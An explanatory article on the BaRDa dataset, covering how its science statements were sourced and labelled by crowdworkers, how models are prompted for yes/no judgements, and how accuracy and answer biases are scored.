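# Measuring language models' factual accuracy on simple science statements against crowdworkers' true/false labels

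## What is being measured when a model judges a simple science statement?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and in learning to predict that writing it also learns much about its subjects. To measure this knowledge, researchers can show the model a short science statement, such as "metal conducts electricity", ask whether it is true, and compare the answer with a label supplied by people. In *BARDA*, Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) ran this test with 9,000 statements on four models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The three worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and released the statements in December 2023 as BaRDa, short for Belief and Reasoning Dataset.

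A language model answers questions by predicting the next word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), shows how a model can learn facts this way. The best continuation of "The square root of 4 is" is "2", so a model that learns to predict it has learned a piece of arithmetic. From a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers", a model can learn that all three are kinds of flower. Answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so the most probable continuation of a question is an answer. Developers strengthen this tendency with further training on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions. After "Is it true that metal conducts electricity?" the model produces "yes" because "yes" is a likely next word. It doesn't need to consult a list of facts to do this, which is one reason people disagree about what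 a correct "yes" shows.

In this kind of test, a statement is one short declarative sentence about the world that a person can judge true or false. Its gold label is the answer the dataset treats as correct. A model's factual accuracy is the share of statements on which its answer matches the gold label. The four statements below and their gold labels come from the BaRDa paper, but the model and its answers are imaginary.

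| Statement | Gold label | Model's answer | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| metal conducts electricity | true | true | yes |
| Frozen water is solid water. | true | false | no |
| wood conducts electricity | false | false | yes |
| All solids float on water. | false | false | yes |

This model matches three labels out of four, so its factual accuracy is 75%. Its one miss is realistic, since GPT-3 curie, the smallest of the four real models, did call "Frozen water is solid water" false. It also called "All solids float on water" true. Even GPT-4, the largest, called "Humans have hearts" false.

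A gold label is only as reliable as its source. The table of examples that opens the BaRDa paper labels "copper is magnetic" true, although a magnet will not pick up copper, so a model that answered "no" would be marked wrong. For a large part of BaRDa, the labels came from votes among three crowdworkers, people paid per small task on an online platform, in this case Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon's documentation describes it as a marketplace where "requesters" post tasks and workers find and accept them. Kauffman (2026), who did such tasks full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the platform opened in late 2005, that more than 500,000 workers once had accounts there, and that the tasks typically paid too little. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), it closed permanently on September 30, 2026, so nobody can now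 put the same statements to its workers again.

### What counts as a simple science statement

Clark and colleagues describe their material as "simple, general, science-oriented statements", as distinct from encyclopedic statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and assertions that run over several sentences. An encyclopedic statement usually concerns one named thing and is stated explicitly in a reference work, whereas a general science statement concerns a whole kind of thing and can be so obvious that hardly anyone writes it down. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) searched 280 gigabytes of web text for the answer to a school question about minerals and found no sentence close to saying that one can tell a material's lustre by looking. Longer assertions may be half true and half false, in which case neither label fits.

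In practice, the boundary is not strict. The paper's examples of BaRDa statements include "The Dodo was flightless", which reads like a line from an encyclopedia, and "fish have been on earth for 300000000 years", which depends on a number.

Many of the others are far plainer ("Nut is a kind of food"). Their plainness goes back to an earlier project, *WorldTree*, in which Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) set out to write down everything a machine would need to explain the answer to an elementary science question, including things a five-year-old already knows. One of their questions asks which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. For a teacher, it is enough to say that bark is a protective covering. For a young child, the explanation also has to include that fire harms trees, that protecting something means preventing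 harm, and that a tree is a kind of living thing. A chain of reasoning needs such sentences, even though they look too trivial to test anyone on.

Many of these sentences are generics, which are generalisations without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) describes tolerance of exceptions as their hallmark. For example, "birds fly" is true although penguins do not fly. Whether a generic is true does not depend simply on how many cases fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten people are.

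### Facts apart from reasoning

An exam question tests facts and inference together. For example, one question asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it, and offers luster, mass, weight and hardness. A model that picks hardness may have a fact about hardness wrong, or it may have every relevant fact right and combine them badly. It scores zero either way, so a developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model needs better facts or better inference.

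Clark and colleagues wanted separate scores for factual accuracy and reasoning accuracy. Their test had models judge proposed entailments as well as single statements. An entailment is a reasoning step in which a person who accepted the premises would reasonably accept the conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. For example, if magnets could pick up wooden objects, and a pencil is made of wood, then a magnet could pick up a pencil. The first premise and the conclusion are false, but the step is valid. A model loses factual accuracy if it labels the first premise true, and reasoning accuracy if it labels the step invalid. Reasoning accuracy is the share of proposed steps for which the model's label of valid or invalid matches the gold label.

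A reasoning step can also be invalid even if every statement in it is true. Armour is made of metal, metal conducts heat, and armour conducts electricity, but the first two facts don't show the third. Errors can cancel out, too. Someone who thinks that armour is made of wood and that wood conducts electricity will validly conclude that armour conducts electricity, and an examiner would mark the answer right. An exam score can therefore overstate a model's knowledge of the facts as well as understate it.

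In earlier work, the researchers behind BaRDa had noticed that models tend to accept a reasoning step as valid when all the statements in it are true, a habit that psychologists call belief bias in human subjects. A model with this habit could pass for a good reasoner on a test with only true statements, so the researchers deliberately included false ones as premises and conclusions in BaRDa's reasoning steps. The factual half of the test uses these same false statements. The researchers did not choose them as a sample of the mistakes that people or models commonly make about science, so a model's score on them does not estimate how often it would accept such mistakes as true.

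The B in BaRDa stands for "belief". *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) had already defined the term: saying that a model believes X means only that it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?". The paper uses "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the model's opinions may be wrong. On this definition, factual accuracy is the rate at which a model's beliefs agree with the gold labels. A more demanding definition would also consider whether the model answers "yes" to paraphrases of X and to its consequences, an option that *Entailer* mentions but does not adopt.

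Clark and colleagues present BaRDa's two measures, factual accuracy and reasoning accuracy, as indirect measures of truthfulness and honesty, which they consider critical to verify in any AI system people are to depend on. Following a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and others, they define a truthful system as one whose statements are factually correct and an honest system as one that believes what it says. The link between factual accuracy and truthfulness is fairly direct, though narrow, since the statements cover only elementary science. The link between reasoning accuracy and honesty seems much weaker. The argument for it is that a system that says birds can fly, and means it, should also say that sparrows can fly. But a system can believe what it says and still miss a consequence of that belief because it reasons badly.

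### From school exams to BaRDa

BaRDa came out of about five years of work on school science, most of it at the Allen Institute. That work began in 2018 with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 questions that examiners had written for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues set apart the 2,590 questions that two simple methods, text search and word co-occurrence counts, both got wrong. None of the neural models they tried did significantly better than guessing on these questions.

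For WorldTree, from the same year, Jansen and colleagues assembled explanations of the answers to about 1,680 elementary questions from a store of 4,950 one-sentence facts. A second version, in 2020, had about 9,000 facts, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). For *QASC* (2020), by Khot, Clark and colleagues, crowdworkers started from facts instead of questions. They took one fact from a list of 928, more than a third of them from WorldTree, looked for another that would combine with it, and wrote a question that needs both. Each of the 9,980 resulting questions comes with a record of the two facts that answer it.

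These collections lacked an explicit account of how the facts lead to the answer, one inference at a time. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) supplied one for 1,840 ARC questions. Three graduate and undergraduate students, trained for the task, spent about 600 paid hours connecting facts into trees that end in the correct answer. The resulting dataset, EntailmentBank, contains only good reasoning from facts that its makers took to be true. Tafjord and colleagues added bad examples for Entailer, their 2022 system. They had a model produce supporting premises for the wrong answer options of EntailmentBank's questions, and paid crowdworkers to mark which premises were false and which steps did not follow.

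BaRDa combines material from EntailmentBank with premises written by Entailer and GPT-3. Its contribution was to turn this collection into a test that scores facts and reasoning separately. Its 9,000 statements are the premises and conclusions of 3,000 proposed reasoning steps.

The four models in that first test are all from OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-3 curie is a smaller version of GPT-3, with 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 davinci is the full-sized version. GPT-3.5 is the version of the ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered to programmers, and GPT-4 was the newest in the series when the paper appeared. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but the davinci version in the test came out in November 2022, and OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 version and GPT-4 in March 2023. Three of the four models therefore appeared within about four months of one another, and curie differs from davinci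 mainly in size. A rise in factual accuracy from curie to GPT-4 thus partly reflects the difference between small and large models, and only partly reflects progress over time.

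## Where do the statements come from, and who decided which are true?

Clark and colleagues collected BaRDa's 3,000 reasoning steps from three sources. Annotators wrote 500 for EntailmentBank, the Entailer model generated 1,000 to support wrong exam answers, and GPT-3 generated 1,500 to support science facts from QASC. Crowdworkers voted on whether the premises written by the two models were true. The other statements were labeled according to their source, without a vote. For example, facts in EntailmentBank count as true and wrong exam answers count as false.

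### Steps that people wrote

Dalvi and colleagues gave each EntailmentBank annotator an exam question, its correct answer and a pool of WorldTree facts that a search program had ranked as relevant. The annotator usually combined a couple of these facts into a new sentence, then kept combining the result with further facts until a sentence answered the question. For example, "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" together give "an animal's shell is usually hard for protection". If the pool lacked a necessary fact, the annotator could add it. A different annotator then reviewed every step. The whole process took about 20 minutes per question.

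The statements in these trees come partly from WorldTree and partly from the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues trained the annotators to make each step a reasonable inference, keep it small, spell out what a young child would need to know, build complex conclusions from simpler facts, and stay relevant to the question. They did not list truth as a requirement, presumably because the annotators worked from facts that WorldTree's makers believed and towards an answer that examiners had marked correct. Clark and colleagues also assumed that the statements were true, and labelled those in all 500 steps accordingly.

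The label "true" is probably safe for most of the sentences taken from the trees. But some trees need sentences describing the situation in the exam question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill", an example given by Dalvi and colleagues. That sentence is true within the tree because it is part of the question's setup, but on its own it is neither true nor false, so a model asked about it has no good answer. Any sentence of this kind that reached BaRDa would be labeled "true".

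It is not entirely clear which steps Clark and colleagues used. They say they took only the top level of each tree, which would give one step per tree, but they report 500 steps from 177 trees. EntailmentBank's trees average 3.2 steps, so 177 of them would contain about 570. The 500 must include many steps from lower levels, whose conclusions are intermediate sentences that annotators wrote to reach the answer.

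### Steps that Entailer wrote for wrong answers

To get false statements, Tafjord and colleagues took 1,313 of EntailmentBank's questions, each with one correct and three wrong options, and turned the wrong options into statements. If a question asks whether the sky is blue or yellow, the wrong option becomes "The sky is yellow." They then had an early version of Entailer, trained only on good reasoning, write premises for each statement, which it does even when the statement is absurd. In one of their examples, the statement is that a rabbit has six legs, and the premises are that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The inference is valid and the first premise is true, but the second is false.

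In normal use, Entailer then classifies each premise it has generated as true or false, and discards those it classifies as false. Tafjord and colleagues omitted this check when they generated the bad examples. The false premises are therefore sentences that Entailer could generate, but not necessarily ones it would have classified as true.

Three wrong options for each of 1,313 questions gave 3,939 steps. To keep the crowdworkers' task simple, the researchers dropped the few steps with more than two premises, which left 3,673. BaRDa's 1,000 steps come from this pool. Crowdworkers labeled the premises by vote, and Clark and colleagues treated the conclusions as false.

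A wrong answer can still produce a true statement. Suppose a question asks which material is the best conductor, and the options include silver and iron. If the rewording drops "best", the wrong option becomes "iron is a conductor", which is true. Tafjord and colleagues evidently expected such cases, because their form let crowdworkers report that a supposedly wrong answer looked correct. Counting how often they did so would show how safe it is to assume that wrong answers produce false statements.

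### Steps that GPT-3 wrote for true facts

For the largest group, Clark and colleagues started with what they call core facts, which they took as true. These came from QASC, a collection of questions whose answers each depend on two facts. GPT-3 wrote premises to support the core facts, and crowdworkers again voted on the premises. Unlike the wrong exam answers, this source can supply steps in which every statement is true but the inference fails, because a model can argue badly for a true conclusion.

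The origin of the core facts is uncertain. Khot and colleagues began QASC with 928 seed facts, picking 356 from WorldTree, 123 from an extension of WorldTree to middle-school science, and 449 from the CK-12 Foundation, which publishes free school materials. But BaRDa has 1,500 conclusions, and Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), who include all three of BaRDa's authors, report in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that it uses each only once. At least 572 of the conclusions must therefore come from somewhere other than those seed facts.

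The statements could also have come from two other lists of facts in QASC. One contains the second facts, which crowdworkers found among 17 million sentences from the web, and the other contains the new sentences they wrote by combining each seed fact with its second fact. For example, they combined "Differential heating of air produces wind" with a sentence about using wind to produce electricity, and wrote "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production." If BaRDa's conclusions include such combined sentences, the assumption that they are true rests partly on crowdworkers' ability to write correct sentences, rather than on a vote about whether the sentences are true.

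### How many labels rest on a vote

The table below divides the labels by source. Clark and colleagues do not publish these figures, which are calculated from the number of steps by assuming two premises per step. That assumption fits the total, since 3,000 steps with three statements each make 9,000 statements.

| Source | Steps | Conclusions | Premises | Labels assumed | Labels voted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
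| EntailmentBank | 500 | assumed true | assumed true | 1,500 | 0 |
| Entailer, for wrong exam answers | 1,000 | assumed false | voted on | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-3, for QASC facts | 1,500 | assumed true | voted on | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | | | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Roughly 4,000 of the 9,000 labels are assumptions, and crowdworkers decided the other 5,000 by majority vote. The dataset labels 6,681 statements true and 2,319 false. If all 1,000 wrong exam answers are among the false statements, about 43% of the false labels depend on the assumption that a wrong exam answer makes a false statement. Crowdworkers would then have voted only 1,319 of their 5,000 premises false and about 74% true.

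These proportions partly reflect the dataset's design. Clark and colleagues chose steps based on whether the statements were true and whether the inference was valid, so the share of true statements in BaRDa does not show how often GPT-3 or Entailer writes something true.

### What the crowdworkers saw

Tafjord and colleagues reproduce the instructions for the Entailer steps in an appendix. They told crowdworkers that a computer program was trying to answer science questions by combining two facts, and asked them to work out where it had gone wrong. In the first worked example, the question is which animal can fly. The correct answer is an eagle, but the program chose a dog by combining the statements that dogs are animals and that animals can fly.

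For each premise, the crowdworker answered "Is the sentence generally true?" with yes, no or unsure. In the example, "dogs are animals" is true and "animals can fly" is not. The crowdworker then judged whether the conclusion would follow if both premises were true. When the premises and the reasoning both looked fine, the crowdworker could answer a last question by saying that the answer seemed right after all, that the facts did not hold in this particular situation, or that the program had left out some further fact.

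Crowdworkers were instructed to answer "yes" if a sentence was generally true "in a commonsense way", even if it had exceptions. This suits generic statements such as "birds fly", but it leaves each crowdworker to decide how many exceptions are too many. Crowdworkers were also told to ignore capitalization, so that "o is the chemical symbol for oxygen" would count as true, and to choose "unsure" if a sentence was very ambiguous or made no sense.

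BaRDa's crowdworkers could search the web to check a fact, so their votes can reflect a search as well as what they remembered from school. Tafjord and colleagues warned them that some of their work would be inspected by hand and might be rejected if it contained too many errors. Statements about elementary science are easier to judge than those about many other subjects. When Weir and colleagues built their own collection of reasoning steps, they asked annotators to rate the truth of school-science premises but not of premises based on Wikipedia, since few people know facts such as an actor's birth year.

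Crowdworkers also had more context than the models tested later. They saw the exam question, the correct answer and the program's reasoning before they judged a premise, while the models were given only the statement. This makes no difference for "dogs are animals", but a vaguer statement may be hard to interpret without the question it came from.

### The notice that every answer was wrong

The most questionable part of the instructions is a notice that the computer had chosen the wrong answer in every example. A note near the end repeated that all the conclusions were meant to be false. Crowdworkers therefore knew before reading the premises that there was a fault to find.

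Some of this information is useful because a valid inference with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A crowdworker who judges the reasoning valid but the conclusion false therefore has good reason to recheck the premises. In the rabbit example, the premise to recheck is the claim that animals have six legs.

The problem is with statements that are true on a generous reading. Suppose the program concludes that a rusty nail is shiny because it is made of metal and metal is shiny. Someone who read "metal is shiny" on its own would probably call it generally true, but someone looking for the fault in this argument might well call it false. The form offered a better response, which was to mark both premises true and then say that they did not hold in this situation, but that option came last, after the judgments on the premises.

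*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators who see some kinds of object more often than others for a while may start to assume that those kinds are more common. The guide is about marking objects in images, but an unbroken run of wrong answers could likewise lead crowdworkers to expect false premises. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that biases in crowdsourced language datasets can come from the instructions that the datasets' creators write, as well as from the annotators' habits.

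The notice probably added some "no" votes on borderline premises, but the size of this effect is unknown. A simple way to measure it would be to have one group of raters judge the premises with the notice and another group without it.

The notice also cannot have been accurate for the 3,000 premises that GPT-3 wrote, because their conclusions were supposed to be true. Either the crowdworkers received different instructions for those premises or they were misinformed. Weir and colleagues describe the instructions for both sets as very high-level, and say they simply asked whether the reasoning goes wrong. This suggests the two tasks were similar, but it does not establish what the crowdworkers who judged GPT-3's premises believed about the conclusions.

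### From three ratings to one label

Three crowdworkers rated each Entailer step, answering yes, no or unsure on whether each premise was true. If all three gave different answers, Tafjord and colleagues collected three more ratings, and dropped the premise if there was still no majority. They ended up with labels for 7,013 of the at most 7,346 premises in the 3,673 steps, a loss of less than 5%. They lost nearly 8% of the judgments on whether a step was valid, which suggests that people found it harder to agree about reasoning than about facts.

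The BaRDa paper confirms that three crowdworkers rated each item and that the majority decided the label. The wording of the question, the notice about wrong answers and the second round of ratings come from the Entailer paper. The second round probably matters little for BaRDa, because Clark and colleagues later selected the steps on which crowdworkers agreed most, and a premise that got three different answers from its first three raters was unlikely to be among them.

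### Keeping the steps that people agreed on

This selection removed most of the steps. Weir and colleagues, who obtained the data from before the selection, count about 3,700 Entailer steps and 24,400 GPT-3 steps. BaRDa has 1,000 of the Entailer steps (about 27%) and 1,500 of the GPT-3 steps (about 6%). Clark and colleagues wanted set numbers of each type, so they may have left out many steps on which everyone agreed.

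Steps were selected by agreement because the votes were noisy. Weir and colleagues found that raters gave matching labels for whether a step was valid 70% of the time for the Entailer steps and 61% of the time for the GPT-3 steps. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that happen by chance, was only 0.34 and 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weir and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the brief instructions, which left each crowdworker to decide how strict to be. If two people call a step valid and one calls it invalid, a model that sides with the minority may well be right, and a test that marks it wrong measures very little. Dropping such steps gives cleaner labels without having to rate everything again.

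These agreement figures are for the steps, and there are none for the truth of the premises. The premises were probably less contentious than the steps, since Tafjord and colleagues had to drop so few of them.

The selection removes doubtful statements. Tafjord and colleagues give "Claws are used for cracking open shells" as an example of a vague fact, from a separate evaluation in which colleagues at their institute judged Entailer's premises. The judges were unsure about nearly all the premises they did not accept, and called only one incorrect. Language models often write vague statements like the one about claws, and these are the most likely to split a vote. A dataset that favours agreement will have fewer of them than the models originally produced, so factual accuracy on BaRDa mostly describes how a model handles statements that people find easy to judge.

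Weir and colleagues instead kept the hard cases. Four of them rated 1,000 steps on scales from 1 to 5, rather than yes or no, using a list of more than 30 conditions. A fact that was true in nearly all cases still earned a 5 if the exceptions were extreme and unrelated to the question. Before discussing their differences, the raters agreed on 79% of the steps, with an alpha of 0.53. This was better agreement than the crowdworkers reached, but it took far more work per step, and some disagreement remained even though the raters were careful and had detailed rules.

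A label can be wrong even when three people agree on it. A year earlier, the Entailer paper had used the mislabelled statement "copper is magnetic" as its example of a false belief that a user corrects.

### A mismatch in the counts

Clark and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the steps. Their list of how many steps they sampled from each source implies at least 1,500 invalid ones, but their table of totals shows 1,213. The revised version of the paper, which they posted in March 2024, three months after the first, has the same mismatch.

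The list and the table give different counts of steps that combine true statements with an invalid inference. The list implies at least 1,000, but the table has 541. One entry in the list looks like a mistake, because it assigns this type to steps from Entailer. Those steps end in wrong exam answers, so by the paper's own definitions their statements cannot all be true. If the entry should have described false statements with a valid inference, the list and the table can both be right. This is a guess, but it is the simplest correction that works.

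The mismatch is in the labels of the steps, not of the statements. It doesn't change the split between assumed and voted labels, which depends only on how many steps came from each source. Counting the step types from each source in the released data would show which of the two figures is wrong.

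## How is a model's answer obtained and turned into a score?

Clark and colleagues put each statement to a model in a few-shot prompt, which gives a few solved examples before the real question. The prompt opens by requesting a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", with no explanation. Ten solved examples follow in the form "Is it true that ...?", five with the answer "yes" and five with "no". The examples include "a bluebird is a kind of animal" (yes) and "a rainbow is a kind of electromagnetic discharge" (no). The prompt then repeats the request for one word and ends with "Is it true that" and the statement to assess. A program searches the model's reply for "yes" or "no".

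The examples are the model's only guide to what counts as true. The prompt omits the crowdworkers' rule that a sentence can be generally true despite exceptions, so a model that reads generic statements strictly might answer "no" where crowdworkers said "yes". One example hints at the rule by giving "yes" for the statement that building a new highway through "the area" harms the ecosystem, although the area isn't identified. The false examples have little variety, as three of the five are statements that the moon's surface consists of water, gases or oceans.

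Few-shot prompts push models towards the most common answer among the examples, and towards the answers that come last, according to research from 2021 described in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). BaRDa's prompt avoids the first problem because its examples are split evenly between the two answers. Its last two examples both have the answer "yes", which might tip a few close decisions that way.

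Clark and colleagues report that the reply was typically just "yes" or "no". They do not say how they scored replies with both words or neither, but this probably affected very few statements. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five newer models for one-word answers, and 99.4% of 152,788 replies contained only "yes" or "no". However, Hasan and colleagues, who gave no solved examples, found that up to 96% of the replies from one small model, Qwen3 4B, did not follow the requested format, so they restricted its output to the two permitted words.

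### Other ways to get an answer

A researcher can use the probabilities a model gives to possible next words instead of its written reply. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) did this with true/false statements about short stories in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for "false", and recorded "true" if it had more than half of the combined total. If "true" has 0.30 and "false" has 0.20, "true" has 60% of the combined total and is recorded as the answer. The other 0.50, which belongs to other words, is ignored. This method produces an answer for every statement and shows how close the decision was. It also lets a researcher move the 50% threshold for a model that favours one answer. But it requires access to the probabilities, and they had to leave out Google's Gemini because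 its programming interface did not provide them.

Dividing by the combined probability of "True" and "False" is important. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested several such scores on about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In English, the raw probability of "True" reached 0.618, and dividing it by the combined probability raised this to 0.744. Their own method reached 0.778. It compares how probable the statement's own words are after a description of factual text and after a description of non-factual text, without asking the model for a verdict.

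Another option is to ask an open question, such as "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?", and have a second model grade the answer, so that guessing no longer earns half the marks. Epoch AI, an AI research group, uses this method to run *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 short factual questions. The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grader can also handle replies that a word search would misread. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid rules for extracting answers had made models look much more sensitive to prompt wording than they were. For one model, Gemma-2.0, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when another model did the grading. However, the grader's own mistakes affect the score.

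BaRDa's prompt gives a model no way to say it doesn't know, although the crowdworkers could choose "unsure". Under plain accuracy, "unsure" would score no higher than a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. When an evaluation does let models abstain, they can do so often. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims directly, and it labelled nearly half of them "Not Enough Evidence".

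Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A model that declines 82% of the questions cannot score above 18%, however much it knows. Epoch AI therefore tested 12 models with the bare questions and with nine instructions against abstaining. Since August 27, 2026, it has used one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the earlier scores. These questions were chosen to be hard, so refusals would surely be rarer for simple statements such as "metal conducts electricity". Still, a comparison of two models' knowledge can be badly misleading if one answers far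 more often than the other.

The last alternative is to let the model reason before it answers. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that models tended to choose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so its experiments included an instruction to solve it first. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning raised the average score of six models across seven tests from 61.4% to 66.2%. The gains were larger on tests of calculation and reasoning than on HeadQA, a test of medical exam questions on which the models already did well. I would be surprised if reasoning helped as much with elementary science statements as it did with calculations.

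BaRDa's ban on explanations makes sense because a model that reasons first may work out a fact it could not have recalled, and Clark and colleagues wanted to score facts apart from reasoning. A one-word reply doesn't guarantee this separation with newer models, many of which reason before they write anything the user sees. Hasan and colleagues could switch this reasoning off in Qwen 3, but in OpenAI's GPT-oss they could only turn it down to the lowest setting.

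### From answers to a score

Suppose a test has T true statements and F false ones. A model answers "yes" to a of the true statements and "no" to b of the false ones. Four figures follow:

- accuracy = (a + b) / (T + F)
- accuracy on true statements = a / T
- accuracy on false statements = b / F
- balanced accuracy = (a / T + b / F) / 2

Balanced accuracy and plain accuracy both average a model's accuracy on true statements with its accuracy on false ones. Balanced accuracy weights the two equally, while plain accuracy weights each by how many statements of that kind the test contains. An invented example with two models and a test of ten statements, seven of them true, illustrates the difference.

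| Statement | Gold label | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron is a metal. | true | yes | yes |
| Ice is frozen water. | true | yes | yes |
| The sun is a star. | true | yes | yes |
| A whale is a mammal. | true | yes | yes |
| Sound travels through air. | true | yes | no |
| A spider has eight legs. | true | yes | no |
| Plants need light. | true | yes | no |
| Wood is a metal. | false | yes | no |
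| A spider is an insect. | false | yes | no |
| The moon makes its own light. | false | yes | no |

Both models match seven of the ten labels, an accuracy of 70%. Model A gets all seven true statements right and all three false ones wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Model B gets four of the seven true statements (57%) and all three false ones (100%) right, so its balanced accuracy is 79%. Model A's answers give no information about whether a statement is true, because it would answer "yes" to any statement. Model B tends to answer "no", but when it answers "yes", that is evidence that the statement is true.

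A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50% on any mix of statements. But the average doesn't show whether a model is much more accurate on one label than the other, as Model B is. Hasan and colleagues therefore report the lower of the two accuracies, which would be 0% for Model A and 57% for Model B. They tested 29 models on questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might", and only 9 scored above 50% on this stricter measure.

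Clark and colleagues report plain accuracy for BaRDa. Since about 74% of its statements are labeled "true", a tendency to answer "yes" raises a model's score and a tendency to answer "no" lowers it.

### How far models lean towards "yes" or "no"

GPT-3.5, one of the models in the BaRDa test, leaned heavily towards "yes" in a similar test. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) asked models "Is it true that ...?" about 500 true and 500 false statements, with "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" as the options. GPT-3.5 got 89.8% of the true statements right but only 49.4% of the false ones, a balanced accuracy of 69.6%. With BaRDa's mix of labels, the same two rates would give a plain accuracy of 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned the other way, getting 86.2% of the true statements and 96.8% of the false ones right.

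The average lean toward answering "true" seems to have faded in newer models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the published version of this study, gives averages for 24 models. Models from before May 2024 averaged 84.8% accuracy on true statements and 71.5% on false ones, while newer models averaged 91.1% and 91.5%.

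Individual models can lean in opposite directions even when their average shows no lean. Hasan and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy on questions with the answer "no" from its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes". The difference was +84 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model and −60 for IBM's Granite 3.2. It was +10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −25 for Claude Opus 4.7, so even models from the same developer can differ.

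Braun found a bias towards "no" in all five models he tested on English legal texts. He first offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void", and then asked the same thing as a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"). Answers equivalent to the second option rose by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when he asked whether they disagreed with the statement, so disagreement does not explain the rise. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Legal clauses differ greatly from school science, and I would not apply his percentages to BaRDa, but the result rules out a correction that assumes every model says "yes" too often.

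Models sometimes favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Street and colleagues asked whether a statement was "true or false", then whether it was "false or true". The change cut the share of "true" answers from 73.2% to 47.1% for Google's PaLM and from 43.9% to 22.9% for GPT-3.5, but had no such effect on GPT-4. Another Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) used the same kind of swap to distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for a position in models that judge statements about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly chose "true" in either position, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly chose option A, whether that was "true" or "false". BaRDa's prompt always names "yes" before "no", so its scores cannot distinguish these preferences.

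Small changes in wording affect accuracy fairly little as long as the question stays positive. In the test by Hasan and colleagues, five phrasings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it correct that" gave average accuracies within four points of one another. Changing "Is it true that" to "Is it false that" cut accuracy from 71.0% to 58.4%, and "Does it not follow that" lowered it to 29.2%. BaRDa's phrasing is therefore a sensible choice.

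Extra instructions can have a larger effect. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity instead of its text. Telling Mistral-7B to interpret claims literally and beware of common myths raised the accuracy of one probe trained without labels from 66% to 79%. A probe trained on the correct labels scored 81% with or without the instruction, which suggests that the relevant information was present either way and the instruction made it easier to find.

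Wording can change which question a model answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten models a user's statement of belief and asked whether the user held that belief. The correct answer was always "yes", but the models often judged whether the belief was true instead. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". In BaRDa, the question is whether a statement is true, so this confusion is unlikely to arise.

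### One prompt for every model

Clark and colleagues accept that better prompts or more examples might change their scores, but argue that giving all four models the same prompts helps to keep the comparison valid. This does prevent one kind of unfairness, since a researcher who writes a separate prompt for each model may work harder on a favourite. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) showed that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their default prompts could change the ranking. It tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

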